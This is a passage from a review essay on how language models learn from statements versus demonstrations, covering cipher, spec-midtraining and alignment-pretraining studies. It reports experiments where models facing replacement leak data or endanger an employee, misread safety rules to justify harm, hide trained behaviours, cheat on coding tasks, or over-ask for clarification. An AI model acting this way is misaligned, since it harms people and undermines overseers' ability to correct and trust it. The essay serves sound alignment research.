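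In the retroactive order, the method of practice mattered more than model size. The 1-billion-parameter model that practised with reinforcement learning did better on the arithmetic functions than the 8-billion-parameter model that practised by imitating worked answers. The amount of practice was comparable. For each function, the larger model trained on one worked answer to each of 90 questions, while the smaller model made six attempts at each of 15 questions and was rewarded for success. Training on pairs of good and bad answers gave results in between. So both the model's own attempts and its mistakes seem to help it use code it has already memorised.

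A developer who trains a model on harmless instructions could also enable it to follow harmful ones that someone planted in its pretraining data. Cook and colleagues did not test harmful instructions, and their functions combined only simple operations that the models already knew.

### How much one instruction is worth

The revised version of *Programming by Backprop* adds context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings out of smaller parts. The model trains on a grammar and must later generate text that follows it. The revised version also reports that a single instruction can replace up to 100 worked examples when training Qwen3-14B, an open model by Alibaba.

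That is close to Nguyen and colleagues' estimate for a precise, fully reliable description in a prompt, and source code is about as precise as a description can be.

But "up to 100" is the best case, and it leaves out the examples needed to teach the model to use instructions. Suppose the practice stage uses 100 functions with 90 worked answers each, or 9,000 in total. Even if every later instruction saved 100 examples, it would take 90 new functions to save as many examples as the practice stage used. The method would keep saving examples after that, so it would be attractive to a developer with many procedures to teach and few demonstrations of each.

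Models still followed instructions less reliably when the instructions appeared only in the training data than when they were in the prompt. That fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding about invented celebrities. For a single task, putting the program in the prompt is therefore simpler and works better.

### Ciphers learned from skewed examples

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. The best-known version, ROT13, uses a shift of 13. In an example from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy and colleagues, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" If the letters A to Z have the numbers 0 to 25, the rule for a shift of k is

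new letter = (old letter + k) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26. S is number 18, and 18 + 13 = 31, which leaves a remainder of 5, the number for F.

The formula is the same for every shift, but ROT13 is far more common in web text than the others. McCoy and colleagues found that, as a result, language models encrypt text less well with uncommon shifts. A person who knew the formula might be a little slower with an unfamiliar shift but would not need to learn it separately.

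Cook and colleagues deliberately recreated the imbalance. They invented several ciphers with made-up names and trained two copies of GPT-4o on them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama could not encrypt accurately even after many examples. One copy of GPT-4o trained on encryption problems with correct step-by-step answers. The shifts followed a normal distribution with a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 2. The other copy trained first on LeetCode programs and then on the ciphers' source code, without any encrypted text.

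The skew was severe. If the shifts are rounded to whole numbers, a set of 1,000 problems would contain about this many of each:

| Shift | Expected problems per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 13 | 197 |
| 11 or 15 | 121 each |
| 9 or 17 | 28 each |
| 7 or 19 | 2 each |
| 5 or 21 | 0.08 each |

An even spread over the 25 possible shifts would give 40 problems for each shift. Most sets of this size would contain no problem with a shift of 5, so that shift is in practice a held-out case, much like Italy in the teacher task.

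Before training, GPT-4o scored zero on the ciphers because it didn't know what their names meant. Training on the source code alone brought it to reasonable accuracy, which varied much less across shifts than the accuracy of the copy trained on examples. But the copy trained on examples reached a higher peak accuracy, outperforming the copy trained on code on shifts with enough demonstrations.

Both copies did better again at the smallest and largest shifts, where the new letter is close to the old one. For example, a shift of 25 moves each letter back by one. Some of the variation therefore comes from the difficulty of the task and not the training data.

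All the examples were correct, so a model that had worked out the formula from them would have handled a shift of 5 as well as a shift of 13. The copy trained on examples evidently learned something narrower. It may have memorised pairs of letters, such as S and F for a shift of 13. There are 650 combinations of letter and shift, and the skewed data would have given it plenty of practice with only some of them. This explanation is a guess, because the study did not look inside the model.

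Which copy scores higher depends on the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copy trained on examples gets 90% right for shifts from 11 to 15 and 40% for the rest, while the copy trained on code gets 70% right for every shift. If the test problems had the same skew as the training data, the copy trained on examples would score about 79%, compared with 70% for the copy trained on code. If the test covered all shifts evenly, that copy would score 50%, and the copy trained on code would still score 70%. A developer who tested only on problems like those in the training data would choose the copy trained on examples and might never notice that it does worse on other shifts.

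### The rule and the examples were alternatives

The cipher experiment shows that a model can avoid the effects of skewed examples if it learns the rule instead. No copy of GPT-4o was trained on both the rule and the skewed examples, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would follow the rule if its training set contained both. It also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the rule, because only the copy trained on code had practised on LeetCode programs.

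The rule and the examples give the same answer for every shift, so a model also had no disagreement to resolve, unlike in the teacher task. The examples are just poor practice for some shifts.

GPT-4o had presumably seen far more ROT13 than other shifts during pretraining, so even the copy trained on code had already seen some skewed examples. Its fairly even accuracy across shifts is only weak evidence that a model can follow a rule from fine-tuning despite older statistics, because the made-up names may have kept it from connecting the new ciphers with what it knew about ROT13.

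The obvious next step would be to add the source code to the skewed examples. If this raised accuracy for a shift of 5 without lowering it for 13, the model would be benefiting from both. If accuracy on the rare shifts stayed low, the examples would have kept the model from using the rule. A real conflict would need examples that break the rule, say by moving letters backwards for every shift from 9 to 17. Testing a shift of 5 would then show whether the model followed the source code or extended the pattern. The study's data generation and GPT-4o training together cost a little over $500, so money is unlikely to be an obstacle.

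### From behaviour back to the description

A question about Blaankle contains the word "Blaankle", which the model can match with the code it has stored. Imran and colleagues removed this kind of cue when they had GPT-4o infer a chatbot's name from its behaviour.

This is called out-of-context abduction. Abduction is inference to the best explanation. Someone who sees a wet lawn might infer that it has rained, or that a sprinkler was on if the day is dry and there is one nearby. Here the observations are the chatbot's replies, and the possible explanations are descriptions that the model saw only in training. The training data had 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots, but no examples of their behaviour.

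Pangolin was the only chatbot that GPT-4o recognised. After German replies, the share of answers naming Pangolin rose from 49% to at least 84%, which multiplies the odds by about 5.5 or more. An ideal learner that considered only the three chatbots should have become almost certain, since neither of the others would be expected to answer in German. But the model could also give its real name or none at all, so the remaining answers (up to 16%) may not be errors of inference.

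The failures are harder to explain. Axolotl talks mostly in words that begin with vowels, but GPT-4o called itself Axolotl less often after replies in this style than before. Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and a model can recognise that they are wrong only by checking them. Imran and colleagues suggest that Pangolin may have an advantage because its name can take fewer tokens to write. They add that this wouldn't explain why GPT-4o also described Pangolin's behaviour better than the others'.

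A second experiment also included examples of the behaviour in training. Another model wrote replies in Axolotl's style, and Imran and colleagues sorted them by the proportion of words beginning with a vowel. They then trained GPT-4o in seven rounds of 50 replies each. In the first round, 30% to 40% of the words began with a vowel, and in the last round at least 90% did. The data contained neither Axolotl's name nor a description of its behaviour.

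GPT-4o took four rounds to reach 50% vowel-initial words with the descriptions and seven without them. Neither copy came close to matching its latest training examples, which suggests the behaviour is difficult to learn. With GPT-4o mini, the descriptions made no significant difference.

Four rounds contain 200 example replies and seven contain 350, so the descriptions saved at most 150 examples. They required 300 questions and answers about Axolotl, a considerably less favourable trade than the one for Qwen3-14B. The comparison is rough because later rounds contained stronger examples of the behaviour.

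It is also doubtful that the model learned faster because it had inferred that it was Axolotl. It called itself Axolotl more often until the second round, then less often, apart from a brief recovery in the fifth. By the sixth round the rate was below where it had started. The sharp rise in vowel-initial words began only in the fourth round. If the model had been acting on a conclusion about its identity, the two rates would probably have risen together. It may have forgotten the name during training, a common problem when models train on narrow data.

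A simpler possibility is that the descriptions had linked the name, the idea of words that begin with a vowel, and the words themselves, so training on some of these made the others more likely. Imran and colleagues propose questions that could distinguish such associations from multi-step reasoning. A model that only associates might say its name is Axolotl but be unable to say whether it is named after an amphibian, or which chatbot would not have written the replies.

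The control could also have been stronger. It received no extra training in place of the descriptions, and the descriptions made the other copy write shorter replies, which had unclear effects on the results. Training the control on 900 questions and answers about something else would have dealt with both problems. The experiment tested one behaviour and had a positive result in only one of two models, so the finding needs repeating before it can support much.

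If this holds up, models may be able to use statements from training even when the prompt doesn't name their subject. Imran and colleagues suggest that the same kind of inference could be why models learn more from sources with a good record, since a source's reliability would explain the facts the models observe. The researchers are more worried about reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it. A model that had read about such a flaw might recognise it from the rewards it received during training, even if no prompt mentioned it.

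## Statements that decide how ambiguous demonstrations generalise

A demonstration shows a model what to do but not why. If an assistant turns down the same kind of request in every training example, it could be following a narrow rule, a broad principle or a habit, and these lead to different behaviour in new situations. AI companies have begun to test whether statements can determine which one a model learns, by training it on documents that explain how it should behave and why, as well as on demonstrations of that behaviour.

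A model spec, or constitution, sets out how a company wants its models to behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues from Anthropic and its fellowship programme trained models on synthetic documents that discuss a spec before fine-tuning them on demonstrations.

### Two reasons for preferring cream cheese

In the simplest experiment, the demonstrations were conversations in which an assistant stated its cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with these preferences might value things that are cheap and easy to find, might be fond of American culture, or might have no wider reason.

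Li and colleagues wrote two specs, one that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability and one that explained them by American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The affordability copy then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other copy agreed more with pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained only on the documents showed these values more weakly, so the conversations seem to have strengthened a value that does not appear in them.

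The demonstrations are underspecified, since both specs fit every conversation. A learner needs much less trust in a statement to use it to choose between the specs than to accept it against the evidence of the demonstrations. Suppose a learner finds the two explanations equally likely, and the source is right 60% of the time. If the source says the reason is affordability, the learner should give that explanation a probability of 60%. If the same source said that Italy was an exception to a European pattern, and one country in twenty is an exception, the probability that Italy is one would rise only from 5% to about 7%.

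Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models and asked a stricter question. Documents about American culture might make a model more pro-American whether or not it also trains on the cheese conversations. If the documents change what the model learns from the conversations, the two together should do more than the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = T(both) − T(documents only) − T(conversations only) + T(neither)

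Here T measures how strongly the model shows the value on new subjects.

| Model | Affordability | American culture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160* |
| Gemma | 0.115* | 0.043* |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092* |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199* | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084* | 0.062* |

An asterisk means that the 95% interval excludes zero, though it only just does for Gemma and American culture. The interaction is clear in about half of the cases, and model family doesn't explain which ones. Llama has the strongest interaction for American culture and none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo has the reverse.

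The OLMo, Qwen and Mistral Nemo models trained on documents about American culture were more pro-American without the cheese conversations than with them. OLMo's interaction is still positive because the conversations lowered its pro-American score even more when it hadn't been trained on the documents. This differs greatly from the original idea, in which a document explains a demonstration. Baines and colleagues ran each condition once and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, so these numbers are rough. But they suggest that documents alone can shift a model's values fairly dependably, and that their influence on how it generalises from demonstrations varies from model to model.

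### Why an AI should accept being replaced

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a problem that worries safety researchers. In the test, a model acting as a company's email agent reads messages indicating that it may soon be replaced. It can prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

The spec for this experiment explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single exchanges in which an assistant behaved as the spec described, with no email, tools or hidden threats.

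The comparison method used the same kind of demonstrations, with written reasoning before each answer, but no documents. It followed the first stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about safety rules. The table gives the share of tests in which the model took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
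| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

When Baines and colleagues retested the published models, they got 3% and 11% for the combined method, so the main result holds up. Documents alone gave results far from these figures.

Adding Li and colleagues' documents lowered the log-odds of harmful actions by about 2.9 nats for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.8 for Qwen3-32B. The statements in Meinke and Evans's refusal task had an effect of 0.58 nats. However, those statements went against the demonstrations in half of the cases and totalled about 1,600 sentences, whereas Li and colleagues used tens of millions of tokens.

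The documents also worked when the demonstrations contained no written reasoning. For both models, this combination did better than demonstrations that included reasoning but were used without the documents. That may matter for oversight, because a model trained directly on approved reasoning might learn to write reassuring thoughts that don't reflect what it will do.

Li and colleagues tested how many demonstrations the documents could replace by keeping the documents at 41 million tokens and varying the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same rate of harmful actions. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer without written reasoning and 10 times fewer with it.

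These reductions don't account for the added documents. Cutting 80,000 demonstrations by a factor of 40 removes 78,000. If each had 500 tokens, that would be 39 million tokens, about as much text as the documents contain. The method is more attractive when good demonstrations are hard to write, or when one set of documents can be reused for several rounds of fine-tuning.

The advantage disappeared in one case. With the largest sets of demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero harmful actions whether or not it had been trained on the documents. This is unsurprising, since a learner should need an explanation less as it sees more examples. But when every model scores near zero, the test can't show whether the documents would still help with a harder task, and Li and colleagues ran each condition only once.

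### Rules, reasons and side effects

Developers disagree about whether a spec should consist mainly of rules or reasons. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added enough detailed subrules to match the length of the spec with reasons. The amount of training text was the same for all three.

Adding subrules and adding reasons both reduced harmful actions, but the two differed more in their effect on the models' reasoning. After training on the bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B misused its own policies in 20% of cases, interpreting a safety rule so that it seemed to justify a harmful act. The rate fell to 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 2% with subrules and 0% with reasons. A rule's wording usually leaves some room for interpretation, and stating the reason for the rule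 apparently narrows it.

Developers would benefit if they could predict such effects by reading a spec. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict them. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and fine-tuned four base models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They then measured how much training on each value changed a model's choices on all the others, using about 11,000 invented dilemmas in which two values recommend different actions.

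The similarity of two values' descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with how much the values affected each other, though it should have predicted these effects if the descriptions captured what the model learns. Comparing the model's internal activity on examples of each value gave a correlation of 0.45, against a practical ceiling of about 0.89. Even comparing the text of example responses worked much better than comparing descriptions.

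Liu and colleagues' result shows that a person who finds the descriptions of two values alike still knows very little about how training a model on one will affect the other. Earlier research that they cite found that training a model to be more empathetic can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories, which few people would guess from a definition of empathy. The result doesn't show that descriptions fail to influence a model, because Liu and colleagues trained their models on examples of the values, with no documents about them.

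### Recalling a trait before acting on it

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team described trying the method on Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model than those in the cheese experiment. The team wrote a short list of good traits and used it to generate blog posts, emails, Reddit threads and research papers about a Gemini that has these traits, as well as chat conversations in which an assistant shows them.

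The team tested recall with open questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored how well the answers matched the list. Documents improved these scores much more than conversations did, but the first models trained on documents could name the traits without reliably showing them in a conversation. The weak models of 2023 could similarly recite a chatbot's description without acting on it, so greater ability evidently hasn't closed this gap.

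Baines and colleagues found the same problem with Gemma 3 27B. Prompts that named the charter and reminded the model to follow it had no significant effect on its choice of crew, even though it had trained on 190 million tokens about the charter. Listing all the rules in the prompt did help.

The Google DeepMind team got no positive result from documents for many weeks, and its early attempts often damaged the model's general abilities. It had more success once it started from a pretrained model instead of one that could already chat, and made the documents more realistic and varied. The documents then improved behaviour on most of the team's four safety tests, often adding to the effect of the conversations. The conversations alone improved behaviour on all four, though only mildly on some.

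Conversations also had a drawback. To teach the model to use its initiative sensibly, the team wrote examples in which it asked for clarification of an unclear request. Each example was reasonable by itself, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

The examples fitted two rules, "ask if the request is unclear" and "always ask". If every request in the training data is unclear, both rules predict the replies equally well, so the loss does not favour the more complicated one. If half the requests were clear and had direct answers, a model that always asked would get half the replies wrong. The team found that mixing in ordinary chat data helped prevent strange behaviour of this kind.

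The team suspects documents can cause the same trouble. A document about a trait usually puts the model in a situation that calls for it, so the corpus has the form "if X then Y", where X is the situation and Y is the trait. With too many such documents, a model could reduce its loss by learning "always Y". The documents that worked best also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when to set one aside. The team didn't test this explanation separately, and the arithmetic question came from training on conversations, so it is only indirect evidence about documents.

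Some patterns were unrelated to the traits. For example, many of the synthetic conversations opened by sympathising with the user's feelings. After the team removed these conversations and retrained the model, the share of its replies that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%. The team had also expected the model to become less likely to confirm a user's delusions, but this hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the safety score would have missed that the model had picked up the habit of opening with sympathy.

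### Behaviours learned from documents and from transcripts

A model that learns a behaviour from documents also learns words for it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this makes the behaviour easier to discover. They trained hidden behaviours into Llama models using either documents or conversation transcripts. The models often revealed these behaviours when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. Even then, the models trained on documents revealed them more readily than those trained on transcripts.

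The researchers then had an AI agent investigate each model and guess its hidden behaviour. When the models had the milder form of training against confessions, the agent, using chat alone, succeeded in about 40% of its attempts on models trained on documents and 34% on models trained on transcripts. A tool that made the model continue text outside a chat raised success to 87% for the models trained on documents and helped much less with the others. The documents had been plain text, so a model that continues plain text may write another document of the same kind.

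The average over all the agent's tools ranged from 51% for the easiest group, trained on documents, to 22% for the hardest, trained on transcripts and then trained more strictly against confessing. This is encouraging for developers who want a model to be able to describe its own behaviour, but less reassuring as a guide to finding accidental flaws, which may come from patterns in demonstrations that nobody described.

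Documents and demonstrations also overlap more than these comparisons imply. About half of the documents that Baines and colleagues used contain worked examples of a clerk choosing a crew. With this mix of documents, Gemma 3 12B followed the charter in 65% of the cases where it conflicted with price, compared with 22% for a model given only unrelated text. When the researchers replaced every worked example with description, the figure fell to 37%.

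### Does the effect survive later training?

After one round of demonstrations, companies usually fine-tune their models further and often apply a great deal of reinforcement learning. This later training could overwrite what the documents taught. Two studies from early 2026 used some of the same documents and reached different conclusions.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether the many stories and articles about dangerous AI make models behave dangerously, a worry similar to the one behind Meinke and Evans's scenario of a coup in 2028. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text, so that they could control the text about AI in the training data. For two of the models, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AIs in difficult situations. The AIs chose well in one model's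 documents and badly in the other's.

The test presents a situation and two possible actions, one of which would cause harm but benefit the AI. Most of the questions had about 2,800 matching documents for each kind of choice. Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choices, matching documents | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
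|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs choosing badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs choosing well | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and this effect carried over to the textbook questions. One reason may be that the good documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful action, rejects it and explains why. Ordinary web text probably contains far fewer such cases than stories of AIs going wrong, so the good documents added more new material.

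All the models then went through the same fine-tuning on conversations and on pairs of better and worse replies. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. In log-odds the gap was about 1.7 nats, down from 2.1 before fine-tuning, although the two measurements used different prompts. The bad documents had no similar lasting effect. After fine-tuning, the model trained on them made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text.

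In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

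On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. The gap was smaller still on the textbook questions. On seven tests of ordinary conversation, the copies trained on good and bad documents mostly scored alike, though the copy trained on bad documents did better on one. Both did at least as well as the copy with no documents. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, such as coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

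OpenAI suggests that any text about AI safety may have made the subject more prominent for the model, which could have helped it learn good behaviour later. That would explain why stories about badly behaved AIs sometimes improved its scores, but it would also mean that the model made little use of what the stories described. The researchers add that the documents might have made the models better at detecting that they were being tested, an effect the researchers didn't measure.

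### Why the two studies differ

The content of the documents can't be the main reason, because OpenAI took its documents from the set Tice and colleagues published. The training stage also seems an unlikely cause. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents only at the very end of base training worked nearly as well as spreading them throughout. After the same fine-tuning, the rate of harmful choices was 15.2% when the documents were added at the end and 13.2% when they were spread throughout.

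Differences between the tests explain much more. Where both teams used the same questions, they found effects in the same direction. OpenAI's doubts come from conversations and agentic tasks that look very different from the documents. Tice and colleagues ran no such tests because their models were too small for realistic agentic work. The textbook questions they used were new to the model but still asked it to choose between two actions. The results would be compatible if the documents mainly taught the models how an AI chooses in a short written dilemma.

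Reinforcement learning probably matters too, since Tice and colleagues didn't use any. Baines and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They trained Gemma 4 26B on their charter documents and then on cases where the charter and the price led to the same choice. After ordinary fine-tuning on these cases, the model followed the charter noticeably more than a control model when the two conflicted. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 percentage points, and both models usually chose the cheaper crew.

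When Baines and colleagues let the model reason in writing, it often considered the charter's rules, and sometimes quoted phrases seen only in the documents, then chose the cheaper crew anyway. It could evidently still recall part of the charter, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Reinforcement learning doesn't always weaken the effect of documents, though. They cite work at Anthropic in which the benefits of documents about a constitution lasted through it.

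The experiments also differed in whether later training demonstrated the behaviour that the documents explained, though this difference gets less attention. In Li and colleagues' experiments it did, and the documents had far less effect without those demonstrations. OpenAI's copies were trained on stories about AI and then directly on mathematics and code, which contained no behaviour for the stories to explain. Even the safety examples used by Tice and colleagues were mostly about harmful requests from users, while their documents were about AIs that deceive people or seek power. If statements mainly affect how a model generalises from demonstrations, OpenAI's weak result is roughly what one would expect. Nobody seems to have tested this by adding Li and colleagues' demonstrations to OpenAI's full sequence of training.

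### Later demonstrations that oppose the documents

In all of these experiments, the later training agreed with the documents or had little to do with them. Baines and colleagues also tested later training that conflicted with the documents. In their trading world, replacing 2% of the demonstrations with cases that favoured the cheaper crew reduced the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter from 90% to 13%. They say this erased the documents' effect, but their control models suggest that this claim is too strong for GLM-4.5-Air.

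The same 164 cases also changed the control model, which had read only unrelated text. Its rate of following the charter fell from 37% to 5%. To isolate what the documents still contributed, the table uses the published rates to compare each model with a control that had the same demonstrations, much as Meinke and Evans did. Each figure is the difference, in nats, between the two models' log-odds of choosing the crew that the documents favour rather than its rival.

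| Model | Documents about | Ambiguous demonstrations only | With 2% opposing the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Lowest cost | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Charter | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Lowest cost | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Charter | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Lowest cost | 0.8 | −0.1 |

Little or none of the documents' effect remained in the two Gemma models. In GLM-4.5-Air, about a third of the charter documents' effect remained, and nearly all of the cost documents' effect. Even so, the opposing cases were strong enough to change that model's choices greatly. Each figure comes from a single training run, and log-odds exaggerate small differences near 0%, so the negative value for Gemma 3 27B may be noise. About a tenth of GLM-4.5-Air's answers in the cost comparison were unusable.

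For a developer, the 13% still matters more than the nats, because it measures what the model does. Adding more documents hardly helped, as GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 17% of the time with about a billion tokens on it instead of 190 million. Most of the documents' benefit disappeared when 10% of the demonstrations favoured the charter, 10% favoured the lower price and the rest fitted both.

The opposing cases also changed how the model responded to price. When trained only on ambiguous demonstrations, GLM-4.5-Air kept following the charter even when the charter's crew became much more expensive. When the training data included the 2% of opposing cases, it followed the charter less as the price difference grew. The model seems to have learned to weigh the charter against the cost rather than drop it.

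In the email test, Baines and colleagues then replaced some of Li and colleagues' demonstrations with versions in which the assistant did the opposite of what the spec asks. The table shows the rate of harmful actions for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Share of opposing demonstrations | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

With 2% opposing demonstrations, the documents still helped, but their effect fell from 2.5 to 1.4 nats. At 20%, the midtrained model took harmful actions 67% of the time, about as often as the original model. Qwen3-32B reached its original rate only at 80%.

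Li and colleagues had reported much more resistance to opposing demonstrations. But in that part of their results, the midtrained Qwen2.5-32B started at about 50% harmful actions with no opposing demonstrations, which left it little room to get worse. Their main result for the same condition was 5%. The published models and the new training runs both match the 5% figure, so the steeper decline seems more credible.

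The jump from 6% to 31% is also hard to justify from the evidence. About 200 of the nearly 10,000 demonstrations went against the spec, and the rest showed the intended behaviour. A learner that extrapolated from this mixture would predict bad behaviour about 2% of the time. It should be less certain about the email test, which differs from the demonstrations, but the documents covered exactly this kind of situation and recommended against harm.

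Demonstrations can weaken a statement even without contradicting it. Baines and colleagues invented a new version of Python and trained models on documents describing its rules. The later demonstrations used four of the rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. The researchers chose programming problems whose solutions didn't need four other rules, such as writing "AND" in capitals, so the demonstrations neither used nor broke them.

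The table gives the share of test problems in which a model used the undemonstrated rules when a problem called for them.

| Model | No demonstrations | 256 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Over the same training, GLM-4.5-Air's use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91%. A learner that knew how the researchers had picked the problems would have drawn no conclusion from the absence of the other rules. The models seem either to have treated that absence as part of the pattern or to have forgotten some of what they had read as they trained on narrower data. In one experiment with reinforcement learning and written reasoning, use of the undemonstrated rules did increase but levelled off at around 20%, while use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%.

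A real spec covers far more situations than any set of demonstrations can. Most demonstrations will therefore leave out most of what the spec states, and a developer may need to check that fine-tuning hasn't weakened those parts.
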